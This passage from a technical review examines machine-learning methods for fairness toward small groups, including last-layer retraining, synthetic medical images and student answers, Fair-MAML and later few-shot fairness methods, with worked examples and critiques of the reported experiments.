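| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
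| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Last-layer retraining performs about as well as group DRO with much less computation. It also needs group labels only for the small balanced set, whereas group DRO needs them for all the training data. However, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer on validation data, which the other methods used only to choose settings, so their method learned from more examples.

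Later studies reported that retraining helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this was due to neural collapse, in which a network's representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. If so, the majority would determine where that point lies, and retraining on fresh examples would avoid the problem. But the collapse had not happened even after three times the usual amount of training.

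They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the total amounts fixed. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data. The retrained network did about as well as an ordinary network trained on data with the same balance as the held-out set. The correlation between the two networks' results was above 0.9 on the bird and toxic comment data.

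Hidden group balancing or weak baselines explain the earlier successes. One method used part of the bird benchmark's validation set, which is better balanced than its training set. Another weights each held-out example by exp(−γp), where p is the first model's probability for the correct label and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Since the first model does worst on minority examples, these weights balance the groups without using group labels.

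Last-layer retraining is mostly a way to balance the data with little compute, and it still needs minority examples. With 10 people from group B, a balanced set would contain only 20 people to fit a last layer that can have thousands of parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues use a penalty that sets many parameters to zero, but their smallest groups were larger than this. The method also fails if the network has lost the relevant information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, got better worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from every layer.

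### Generating the missing examples

A generative model learns what real examples look like and produces new ones. If developers train it with descriptions of those examples, they can ask for a specific kind of case, such as a chest scan of a woman over 80 with pneumonia. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) notes that this gives developers more freedom to change the mix of a training set than copying or discarding examples.

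Synthetic examples do not necessarily add information. Suppose 3 of the 10 people in B are positive. A generator that reproduces this rate could supply 10,000 synthetic people, 30% of them positive. A classifier trained on them would be fitted as if the 30% were accurate to within about a percentage point. But with 10 real people, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Any further information about B has to come from unlabelled records, other groups, or the data the generator was first trained on. Patterns from other groups may be wrong for B. A generator trained mostly on images of a rash on fair skin might draw the same redness on dark skin, where the rash looks different. The classifier would then learn to rely on a sign that few dark-skinned patients show. *MedEqualizer* (2025) warns that generative models can repeat or amplify the biases in their training data.

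### Synthetic medical images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, gave early evidence that the approach can help. They trained a diffusion model on labelled and unlabelled images. Such a model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. They generated equal numbers of images from each group and trained a classifier on the real and synthetic images together.

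In one experiment on skin conditions, the training data included at most 100 images from one sex. Adding synthetic images raised the share of high-risk conditions that the classifier found by a relative 27.3% on patients similar to those in the training data and 63.5% on Australian patients. In the Australian data, the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. Upsampling the real images narrowed the gap only slightly.

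Part of this gain may come from the generator's training data, which included unlabelled photographs from the Australian collection. The chest radiograph experiment avoids this problem because the generator trained on nothing from the outside test collection. There, synthetic images improved the average ranking of patients by 5.2% and cut the gap between the sexes by 44.6%.

The benefit over simpler methods can be small. In a task with tissue slides from different hospitals, a classifier trained with synthetic images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate on a new hospital's slides than one trained in the ordinary way, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real images with random colour changes. Ktena and colleagues say that synthetic data should supplement the collection of real data, and that a poor generator can make a classifier confidently wrong about some groups.

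Later studies combined real and synthetic data differently. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained a generator on 68,000 chest radiographs with their reports and used it to make 565,154 synthetic radiographs. Mixing these with the real images improved disease classification by 2.7% on average. Training on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones improved it by 6.5% and cut the gap between groups in missed diagnoses by 19.3%.

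Moroianu and colleagues made the synthetic patients by rewriting each real report for both sexes and four racial categories. This increased the number of images of Asian patients from 2,452 to 97,903. About two thirds of the real images came from white patients, so most synthetic Asian patients probably have a white patient's findings. If a disease tends to take a different form in Asian patients, these images would not show it. The team gave up on 9.4% of the requests, nearly all because a classifier kept failing to recognise the requested race. They attribute this partly to the generator's unbalanced training data.

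Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tested how the order of training affects COVID-19 detection in chest CT scans. They measured performance in ten groups defined by sex and age, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The synthetic set had equal numbers from every combination of sex, age and diagnosis.

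| Training data (CT images) | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that 500 real images are too few to correct the generator's mistakes when mixed with 40,000 synthetic ones, but can adjust the decision boundary if the classifier trains on them last. Balance also mattered, since the classifier always did worse than one trained on real data alone when the synthetic images had the same uneven mix of patients as the real ones.

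The 585 real images in the last row do not include the 62,829 other labelled real images that trained the generator, so the whole process used more real data than the classifier in the first row. Ibrahim and colleagues report 22 training set-ups, but none is the natural comparison, a classifier trained directly on those 62,829 images. The balance by age may also be mostly nominal. A separate classifier identified the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images, and guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time.

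They also used synthetic images for testing. In groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, a synthetic test set gave performance estimates closer to those from a much larger real set than the small real test set did. In bigger groups, the small real test set was more accurate. But the larger real set came mostly from the pool of images that had trained the generator, which probably made the synthetic results look better than they would for new patients.

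Two other projects address the differences between real and synthetic images. *AIM-Fair* (2025) reports that models trained on balanced synthetic data are fairer but less accurate than models trained on biased real data. It therefore starts from the biased model and adjusts only selected parts of it with synthetic images. *FairGen* (2026) trains its generator with feedback based on physicians' preferences, checks whether image quality is equal across groups, and adds reweighting when training the classifier.

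### BRIDGE: building examples from other groups' work

Synthetic text raises the same problem but makes it easier to inspect. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies software that marks short science answers by 13- and 14-year-olds in California. Human markers give each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners write about 14% of the answers, and on the median question only 3.76% of their answers get the top mark. A scoring model trained on so few top-scoring answers from English learners may learn to treat fluent English as a sign of good science.

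The method, BRIDGE, assumes that an answer's scientific content and its style of English are separable.

1. Take a top-scoring answer by a student who is not an English learner, and an answer by an English learner.
2. Ask a large language model, GPT-4o, to express the content of the top-scoring answer in the English learner's style.
3. Train a second model to tell real answers from synthetic ones, and keep only the synthetic answers that it rates as at least 60% likely to be real.
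4. Add these to the training data as top-scoring answers by English learners.

Wang and colleagues chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained on 1% of the training data, which left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners per question. They then added 20 more from different sources. Their main measure is bias amplification, which is how much the model widens the gap between the groups' rates of top marks. If human markers give the top mark to 30% of other students and 10% of English learners, and the model gives it to 31% and 9%, the amplification is 2 percentage points. The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

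| Added examples | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Copies of existing answers | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 2.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Real answers | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| BRIDGE | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Copying and paraphrasing the few existing answers did almost nothing on average, as expected if they add no information about English learners. BRIDGE roughly halved the amplification without a noticeable loss of accuracy. It also beat 20 extra real answers on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its examples isolating the difference between style and content. This advantage was large compared with the variation between runs only on the fifth question. None of the methods helped on the fourth question.

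The amplification is only 3.4% to 9% of the gap that already exists in the human marks, and BRIDGE does not address that gap. If markers undervalue good science in imperfect English, the training labels contain their bias, and adding 20 synthetic answers won't remove it.

The evidence that content and style can be separated is also indirect. A simple classifier can partly tell English learners' answers from other students' answers with the same mark. Wang and colleagues infer that the difference lies in style, because equal marks should mean equal content. But two answers can earn full marks with different evidence or reasoning. If English learners tend to explain a phenomenon differently, BRIDGE would replace their explanations with other students' explanations, and the model would still rarely see a good answer of the kind they write. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation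 may fail in tests that also mark the use of language, and they have not tried the method on long essays.

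## Fair-MAML: learning a starting point from related tasks

Weighting, resampling and most synthetic examples are ways to get more out of a single dataset. Slack, Friedler and Givental instead use other datasets that pose a similar problem. A court with records on only ten local defendants could use records from 25 other courts that have plenty. Their method, Fair-MAML, uses the other courts' records to find a good starting point for a neural network, then adjusts the network using the ten local records.

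### MAML's inner and outer steps

Fair-MAML adds a fairness penalty to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The starting point may hardly matter after thousands of steps, but it matters a great deal after one step on ten examples, so MAML trains the starting point itself.

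- Inner step: for each training task i, copy the current starting point θ and adjust the copy with K examples from the task, so that θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). Here Lᵢ is the task's loss, ∇Lᵢ(θ) is its slope at θ, and α is the step size.
- Outer step: calculate each adjusted copy's loss on new examples from its task, add up the losses, and move the original starting point to lower the total, so that θ ← θ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is another step size.

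The outer step uses the loss after adjustment, so a starting point that performs badly can still be a good one if one adjustment step from it produces a model that performs well.

A model with a single parameter shows the difference from ordinary training. Suppose there are two tasks, with losses

L₁ = ½θ² and L₂ = 1.5(θ − 4)²

The best value of θ is 0 for task 1 and 4 for task 2. The slopes are θ and 3(θ − 4), and the inner step size is 0.3.

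Pooled training, the ordinary approach, minimises the sum of the two losses before any adjustment. The sum is lowest where θ + 3(θ − 4) = 0, which gives θ = 3. For MAML, the loss that counts comes after a step. One step on task 1 changes θ to 0.7θ, and one step on task 2 reduces the distance from 4 to a tenth of what it was. The total loss after one step on each task is therefore

0.245θ² + 0.015(θ − 4)²

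which is lowest at θ ≈ 0.23.

| | Pooled training | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.23 |
| Total loss before adjustment | 6.00 | 21.34 |
| Task 1 after one step | θ = 2.10, loss 2.205 | θ = 0.16, loss 0.013 |
| Task 2 after one step | θ = 3.90, loss 0.015 | θ = 3.62, loss 0.213 |
| Total loss after one step | 2.22 | 0.23 |

Task 2 has a steep loss, so one step nearly solves it from any starting point. Task 1 has a flat loss and improves slowly, so it helps to start close to its solution. Without adjustment, however, MAML's starting point is much worse than the pooled one.

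MAML finds 0.23 by repeating the outer step. At θ = 3 the slope of the after-step total is 0.49 × 3 − 0.03 × 1 = 1.44, so an outer step with β = 0.5 moves the starting point to 2.28, and later steps lower it further. Calculating this slope requires second derivatives, because the inner step itself depends on θ. A version that ignores this dependence needs less computation. In the example it settles at 1.2, with a total loss of 0.47 after one step, still far below the loss from pooled training. Slack and colleagues' workshop paper left this version for future work.

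### How much of the advantage survives with ten examples

The example uses the exact slope of each loss, but a developer with ten labelled cases can only estimate it roughly. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, analyse a linear model that produces exactly these two losses if its one feature has a variance of 1 in task 1 and 3 in task 2. With ten examples per step, their formulas give an expected total loss of 2.05 for MAML and 2.54 for pooled training, excluding the error from noisy labels, which is the same for both. MAML's best starting point moves from 0.23 to about 2.0 because a noisy step on the steep task can overshoot, which makes it risky to start far from that task's solution. MAML's loss is now only about a fifth lower than that of pooled training, compared with a tenfold advantage when the slopes were exact.

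Collins and his co-authors also work out when MAML is worth its extra computation. Some tasks must be much harder than others, in the sense that gradient descent learns them slowly, and the hard tasks must have similar solutions that lie far from those of the easy tasks. With enough examples per task, the ratio of pooled training's avoidable loss to MAML's is roughly

1 + R²/r

where R is the distance between the centres of the hard and easy tasks' solutions, and r is the variance of the hard tasks' solutions. If R² is ten times r, pooled training loses about eleven times as much as MAML, and if R² is half of r, only 1.5 times as much.

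The gain can be large in practice. In one of their tests, a network had to tell apart five handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. When the hard tasks all used similar characters, MAML was 95.4% accurate on new hard tasks, compared with 45.8% for pooled training. But the formula holds only when each task has far more examples than the model has dimensions. A network the size of Slack and colleagues', with about a hundred input features, has around 2,500 parameters. Its effective number of dimensions may be much smaller, but ten examples are probably still too few.

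### K-shot fairness and the penalty

Slack and colleagues want K-shot fairness to produce a model that is both accurate and fair, and to let a developer choose different balances between the two with the same K examples. K is the total number of examples across all classes, so K = 10 in a yes/no task is roughly what Finn and colleagues would call five-shot learning, though ten random examples will often not split evenly between the classes.

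Fair-MAML adds a penalty R, multiplied by a weight γ, to the loss in both the inner and the outer step.

1. Start with random parameters θ.
2. Pick a batch of training tasks at random.
3. From each task i, draw K examples with their features, labels and group membership.
4. Take one step from θ to get the adjusted copy θᵢ′ = θ − α∇[Lᵢ(θ) + γRᵢ(θ)].
5. Draw K new examples from the same task and calculate Lᵢ(θᵢ′) + γRᵢ(θᵢ′).
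6. Add these up over the batch and move the starting point: θ ← θ − β∇Σ[Lᵢ(θᵢ′) + γRᵢ(θᵢ′)].
7. Go back to step 2 until training ends.

For a new task, the developer applies step 4 to its K labelled examples. With γ at zero, the method is plain MAML.

There are two penalties, one for each fairness measure:

R_dp = 1 − (1/|D₀|) × Σ P(f(x) = 1), summed over D₀

R_eop = 1 − (1/|D₀¹|) × Σ P(f(x) = 1), summed over D₀¹

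D₀ is the set of examples from the protected group, D₀¹ is the subset whose true label is positive, and P(f(x) = 1) is the model's predicted probability of a positive label. If the K examples include three people from the protected group, with predicted probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, R_dp is 0.5. Slack and colleagues kept the formulas this simple because the outer step needs their second derivatives, which can be slow to compute.

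Both penalties can only push the protected group's rate upward, and neither depends on the other group. Slack and colleagues present this as a choice of values. In predicting reoffending, they would rather label more Black defendants low-risk than label more of the other defendants high-risk. The drawback is that the penalty keeps pushing past equality. If the model already approves 70% of the protected group and 50% of everyone else, the penalty still pushes the 70% higher. It reaches zero only when the model is certain that every member of the protected group is positive.

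The push can also override the labels. Suppose the loss is the usual log loss, averaged over ten examples, and three of the ten people belong to the protected group, one of them with a negative label. If the model could set that person's probability freely, the label alone would push it to zero. Adding the fairness push with γ = 1 would raise it to 0.7, and the classifier would mark the person positive. If that person were the only one of the ten from the protected group, the probability would be 0.9. A real network cannot adjust one person at a time, so part of the push will also affect similar people in both groups.

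Later work replaces these penalties. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) limits the covariance between group membership and a score for how far each case lies from the decision boundary. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports demographic parity 46% to 89% better than that of an ordinary model pretrained on many tables, with accuracy 5% to 11% lower.

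### A synthetic test with one-sided data

Slack and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, with points drawn from two overlapping clouds. In each of 100 training tasks, a random line through the origin separated positive points above it from negative points below. They also assigned each point to a group, and the link between group and label was stronger in some tasks than in others. In the new task, one cloud was positive and the other negative, so no straight line could separate them completely.

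The networks adapted on five examples, all positive and all from the protected group. This imitates a court that has records on only a few Black defendants, all labelled low-risk. These examples give no direct information about negative cases, and the labels and the penalty both push the network towards predicting "positive". Any correct predictions on negative cases must therefore come from what it learned on the earlier tasks.

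Fair-MAML drew sensible boundaries after one step. A network with the same layers, pretrained on the same tasks with the same penalty, usually failed, although Slack and colleagues had tried four step sizes for it and kept the best. The pretrained network succeeded only when the new task resembled the training tasks.

This is encouraging, but it is only an illustration, because the results are drawings of individual decision boundaries, with no averages over many trials. The recipe Slack and colleagues give for the training tasks also allows positive points below the horizontal axis. For example, the point (−3, −2) lies above a line through the origin with a slope of 1, so it would be positive. They call the new task unfamiliar because they say such points could never occur in training. It still differs from the training tasks, but less than they suggest.

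### Predicting crime in unseen states

The main test uses Communities and Crime, a dataset about American towns and cities. Researchers had compiled it for a police software tool, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The version described in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) covers 1,994 communities and combines 1990 census figures, such as incomes and family sizes, with a 1990 police survey and the FBI's 1995 crime counts.

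Slack and colleagues turned this into a few-shot problem by treating each state as a task. The label is whether a community's violent crime rate is in the top half for its state. A community belongs to the protected group if African Americans are its largest or second-largest racial group. Of the 30 states with at least 20 communities, they used 25 for training and held out 5. From each held-out state they drew ten communities for adaptation (K = 10) and tested on the rest, which could be as few as ten. They varied γ from 0 to 4 for demographic parity and from 0 to 40 for equal opportunity, and averaged three runs at each value.

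Slack and colleagues compared Fair-MAML with two baselines. One was a network with the same layers, trained with the same penalty on all 25 states at once and then fine-tuned on the ten local communities. They tried four step sizes for the fine-tuning and reported the best.

The other was LAFTR, from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018). LAFTR is for an organisation that shares data with others and can't control what they do with it. It trains an encoder, a network that converts each record into a list of numbers, while a second network, the adversary, tries to guess the person's group from the list. The encoder learns to keep the information needed to reconstruct the record but remove what helps the adversary. The recipient then trains a classifier on the encoded data without any fairness constraint. Madras and colleagues prove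 that the best possible adversary's success limits how far any classifier built on the encoded data can depart from demographic parity.

Madras and colleagues tested LAFTR by training an encoder on health insurance records and using it for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient would claim for a particular condition. Compared with a network trained directly on each task, LAFTR reduced the equalized odds gap between older and younger patients by about 20% on average, and it was the fairest of five methods on seven of the ten tasks. But they had data on about 20,000 patients for training, tuning and testing the new classifiers. LAFTR's final classifier has to learn from scratch, and the method was not designed for tasks with only ten examples.

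Fair-MAML gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness on both fairness measures. The pretrained network learned something from the ten communities but did worse. LAFTR gave no useful results with ten examples, however long it trained. It gave reasonable results with 30 examples and 100 passes through them, whereas Fair-MAML had used one pass through ten examples. In a comparison limited to states with at least 60 communities, LAFTR with 50 examples and 100 passes performed about as well as Fair-MAML, doing better on equal opportunity and worse on demographic parity.

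Fair-MAML's advantage over LAFTR is therefore that it needs perhaps 40 fewer labelled examples per state, which matters if labels are expensive. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is outside LAFTR's intended use. The pretrained network is the more informative baseline because it used the same 25 states and the same penalty, and differed from Fair-MAML mainly in how its starting point was learned.

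It's hard to tell how much the ten local communities contributed. Fair-MAML took only one inner step, with a step size of 0.01. In the one-parameter example, a step that small would put MAML's starting point at 2.97, almost the same as pooled training's 3. A network's loss can be much steeper than those two curves, so the local step may still have mattered. But the comparisons don't include Fair-MAML's starting point with no local adjustment as a control. If it had scored about as well, the local examples would have added little, and the fairness would have come from the other states.

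Slack and colleagues report modest results for one held-out state, on which they also tried Fairness Warnings. A model with the demographic parity penalty was 69% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing, and its ratio of selection rates was 0.87. A model with the equal opportunity penalty was 64% accurate, and its ratio of true positive rates was 0.63, so a large gap remained.

### When the ten examples miss a group

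Suppose group B is 10% of the population. The chance that ten random examples include nobody from B is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The penalty is then undefined, because its formula divides by the number of examples from B. Another 39% of draws include exactly one member of B, and the model's score for that person would represent the whole group. The equal opportunity penalty needs members of B with a positive label, who are even rarer.

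| Examples drawn (K) | Nobody from B | No positives from B, base rate 50% | No positives from B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 36% |

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Few-shot Learning with Auxiliary Sets*, also object that fairness constraints stop working when a handful of examples includes few or no members of a group. Shelke, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection*, describe Fair-MAML as sensitive to scarce labels and shifts in the data.

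However, Fair-MAML's outer step adds up the penalty over many tasks and draws, so the accidents of one draw matter much less. If 35% of draws contain nobody from B, the other 65% still train the starting point to treat B fairly. If the new task's draw contains nobody from B, only the last, local step lacks a fairness correction.

But on this reply, the fairness comes from the training tasks, and it carries over only if B's situation in the new place resembles its situation elsewhere. If a local feature makes the classifier unfair to B, ten examples with no one from B won't show it. A local step with no penalty could even undo some of the fairness in the starting point. And if B makes up only 10% of each training task too, many of the draws there contain one member of B, who then carries the weight of a whole group in the penalty.

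The Communities and Crime test probably avoided most of this difficulty. African Americans are the second-largest group in many American towns, so the protected group is likely to be common in most states. The test therefore supports K-shot fairness for a group that is easy to find, but it is much weaker evidence for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, where a developer would most want help.

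### What thirty states can show

Each held-out state is a single test of whether the method works in a new place. Three runs with five held-out states each give at most 15 tests for each value of γ, and fewer if some states were held out more than once. A state with 20 communities has a test set of ten communities, so an accuracy near 70% would have a 95% interval of about ±28 percentage points. Pooling 15 test sets of that size would narrow the interval to about ±7 points.

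Fairness ratios are even less stable. Suppose 4 of the ten test communities belong to the protected group, and the model gives the favourable label to 2 of them and to 3 of the other 6. The ratio is (2/4)/(3/6) = 1, which is perfect parity. One different prediction in the protected group changes the ratio to 0.5 or 1.5. Averaging does not reliably fix this, since the mean of 0.5 and 1.5 is 1 even though neither result is fair.

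The labels also make the problem easier than most real ones. Each state is split at its own median, so about half its communities are positive whatever its crime level. Base rates therefore never differ between the training states and the new one, although such differences are a common reason fairness fails in a new place. Under another common cut-off, described in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), only 122 of the 1,994 communities (6.1%) count as high-crime, and a random sample of ten would include none of them more than half the time. The median split also relies on crime rates for the whole state, including the test communities. A real developer with ten labelled communities wouldn't know the state's median.

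The groups consist of communities, so equal opportunity here means that towns with many Black residents and other towns have the same chance of a correct favourable label. It does not directly measure how a classifier would treat two people in the same town. The protected group is also loosely defined, since it would include a town that is 97% white and 2% Black. Other researchers use the same data with a different rule, which *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives as an African-American share above 0.06. That is the median on the dataset's rescaled numbers, so the rule marks about half of all communities as protected. Results under the two rules are not directly comparable.

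The records also have gaps. The compilers left out cities with missing rape counts, many of them in the Midwest, and 1,675 of the 1,994 communities have no police survey data. If police in every state record a larger share of the crime in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, a model trained on 25 states would learn that bias from all of them.

The limitation Slack and colleagues stress is the number of related tasks. They assume that a developer has many, and they did not test Fair-MAML with only a few. A hospital may well find three or four other hospitals that measure the same features and outcomes in the same way, but finding 25 would be unusual.

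### A retest against simpler methods

Wang and colleagues compared Fair-MAML with several baselines on the same crime data, using 30 states for training, 8 for tuning and 8 for testing. They measured the difference between the two groups' average predicted scores (the parity gap). They also calculated this difference separately for actual positives and actual negatives, then added the two (the odds gap, which can be as high as 2). Lower values are fairer for both measures. They averaged results over 500 test tasks and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows results with five and ten examples of each class.

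| Method | Parity gap, 10 examples | Odds gap, 10 examples | Accuracy, 10 examples | Parity gap, 20 examples | Odds gap, 20 examples | Accuracy, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.558 | 0.952 | 71.8% | 0.443 | 0.832 | 79.2% |
| MAML without the sensitive attribute | 0.359 | 0.732 | 71.1% | 0.300 | 0.569 | 75.7% |
| Fair-MAML, demographic parity penalty | 0.385 | 0.722 | 74.1% | 0.329 | 0.604 | 77.1% |
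| Fair-MAML, equal opportunity penalty | 0.352 | 0.706 | 73.9% | 0.311 | 0.591 | 80.4% |
| Pooled training with a fairness constraint | 0.390 | 0.692 | 74.6% | 0.354 | 0.582 | 77.6% |

Fair-MAML was much fairer than plain MAML, but it was about level with pooled training under a fairness constraint, the baseline it had clearly beaten in the original experiment. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs narrowed the gaps about as much as either penalty, with some loss of accuracy. Every method in the table left the two groups' average scores at least 30 percentage points apart.

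Results on two other datasets were mixed. On the Adult income data, with one task per country and ten examples, the demographic parity penalty lowered the parity gap to 0.313, compared with 0.365 for pooled training and 0.473 for plain MAML. On bank marketing records, both versions of Fair-MAML were less fair than plain MAML, with parity gaps of 0.238 and 0.289 compared with 0.214.

Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune Fair-MAML carefully. They had just as little reason to tune pooled training, so the comparison between those two is more believable than the comparison of either one with the new method. The retest also had more test tasks than the original, though it drew them from only eight states. On balance, the crime data gives little support for the claim that a MAML starting point transfers fairness better than ordinary pretraining. That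 fits the analysis by Collins and colleagues, in which the two approaches give similar results when all the tasks are about equally hard to learn.

### Needing the sensitive attribute in every task

Fair-MAML requires each person's group label in all the training tasks and in the K local examples. It doesn't need the label to make a prediction, unless the developer also uses it as an input. In the crime experiment, this information was readily available because the census records the racial make-up of every community. It can be harder to get for individuals. Shelke and colleagues cite a figure of about 27.5% of participants withholding demographic information because of privacy concerns and experiences of discrimination.

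Missing answers make it more likely that a small sample includes no known member of B. If B is 10% of the population and 27.5% of people decline to answer, the chance of this in ten random examples rises from 35% to 47%. If members of B are more likely to decline, the chance rises further, and those who do answer may differ from the rest of the group.

Every organisation that supplies a training task must also record the same attribute, with the same categories, and be able to use it for this purpose. One hospital might record ethnicity in five categories, another in two, and a third not at all. The third hospital's data could still improve accuracy, but it would not contribute to the fairness penalty.

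A developer can reduce the problem by choosing the local examples, say five from each group, instead of drawing them at random. Every group is then represented, but the developer has to know everyone's group before deciding whose outcomes to label.

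## Later methods that share fairness information across tasks

Fair-MAML's penalty depends only on examples from the protected group, so developers cannot calculate it when their few local examples include none. Two later methods also learn from related tasks. Zhao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constraint that compares both groups, and Wang and colleagues added examples from an earlier task to the local ones.

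### Limiting the covariance between group and distance

A classifier draws a boundary between yes and no, and each person lies at some distance from it, positive on the yes side and negative on the no side. For h examples, the decision-boundary covariance is

DBC = (1/h) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × d(xᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, s̄ is B's share of the examples, and d(xᵢ) is the signed distance. This works out to

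DBC = s̄(1 − s̄) × (B's average distance − A's average distance)

If three of ten people belong to B and have an average distance of 0, and the other seven have an average of 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (−1) = −0.21.

Zero covariance doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose B's four members lie at 3, −1, −1 and −1, and A's four at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Both averages are zero, but the classifier selects 25% of B and 75% of A. The factor s̄(1 − s̄) also shrinks the covariance when one group is small, so the same limit allows a larger gap. A limit of 0.05 allows the averages to differ by 0.2 when the groups are the same size, but by 0.56 when B makes up a tenth of the examples. If there is nobody from B, the covariance is always zero, so the constraint has no effect.

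Zhao and colleagues require |DBC| ≤ c in each task, where c is a small tolerance. Their inner step is

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇[Lᵢ(θ) + λ(|DBCᵢ(θ)| − c)]

with one weight λ for all tasks. The outer step is θ ← θ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), which contains no fairness term, whereas Fair-MAML has one in both steps. Fairness therefore shapes the starting point only indirectly, because training favours starting points from which the constrained step costs little accuracy.

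Zhao and colleagues tested the constraint on handwritten characters and photographs of everyday objects. These images have no natural groups, so the researchers assigned each one a sensitive attribute at random, with a probability that depended on its class. They added the constraint to MAML and to two methods that classify an image by its similarity to labelled ones. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then covariance.

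| Method | Characters (20 classes, 1 example each) | With constraint | Photographs (5 classes, 5 examples each) | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 96.2%, 0.50 | 85.4%, 0.21 | 61.1%, 0.89 | 54.5%, 0.58 |
| Matching Networks | 95.2%, 0.47 | 94.1%, 0.13 | 60.9%, 0.13 | 56.5%, 0.07 |
| Prototypical Networks | 96.6%, 0.46 | 88.7%, 0.03 | 64.2%, 0.14 | 59.9%, 0.06 |

The constraint lowered the covariance every time and reduced accuracy by 1 to 11 points. But with many classes there is no single boundary, so Zhao and colleagues used the network's highest class probability in place of the distance to it. The constraint therefore evens out the network's confidence across groups, whichever class it predicts. The covariance between a yes/no attribute and a probability can't exceed 0.25, yet the reported values reach 0.91, so only comparisons within the table mean much.

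A follow-up by the same team used data about people. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primal-Dual Subgradient Approach for Fair Meta Learning*, gave each task its own weight μ, which they update by

μ ← max(0, μ + α(|DBC| − c))

The weight μ grows while the task exceeds the limit and shrinks once the task is within it. The method learns a starting value for μ along with θ. With the reported settings (ten updates, α = 0.01), a task that exceeds the limit by 0.05 at every update raises its weight by only 0.005 in total, so the weight in a new task stays close to the value learned from earlier tasks.

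With K = 5 on the Adult income data, the gap in selection rates was 0.026 and accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 0.227 and 82.1% for plain MAML. On the crime data, the gap fell from 0.450 to 0.200 and accuracy from 98.4% to 79.0%. The 98.4% is hard to believe because Wang and colleagues got 71.8% from MAML on the same dataset, also with 30 training states. The earlier study's inputs may have included other crime figures that revealed the label.

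### Adding examples from an earlier task

A new task's own examples are too few to measure the fairness gap reliably, so Wang and colleagues' method, FEAST, gives each new task a small auxiliary set of labelled examples from an earlier task.

1. After each training task, FEAST stores the task's few labelled examples, called its support set, in a queue. It also stores their gradient, which is the direction in which the classification loss plus a fairness penalty would move the model's parameters. The oldest set drops out of the queue.
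2. A second network, the generator, learns to predict this gradient from the examples.
3. For a new task, the generator predicts a gradient from the local support set S, and FEAST picks the stored set A whose gradient is closest.
4. The model takes a few gradient steps to lower L(S) + γ[L(A) + M(S, A)], where L is the classification loss plus the fairness penalty, and γ is a weight.

The matching term M is low when local examples have similar internal representations to auxiliary examples from the same group. It gives more weight to local examples that the model predicts have the same label as the auxiliary example. If no local examples come from group B, M has nothing to match for that group, but L(A) still penalises unfairness towards B in the earlier task.

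The generator is the least convincing part. Wang and colleagues introduce it because a gradient from a small, unbalanced set can point the wrong way, but they train it to reproduce gradients from such sets. It may smooth out some sampling errors, but a generator that matched its training targets perfectly would reproduce every error.

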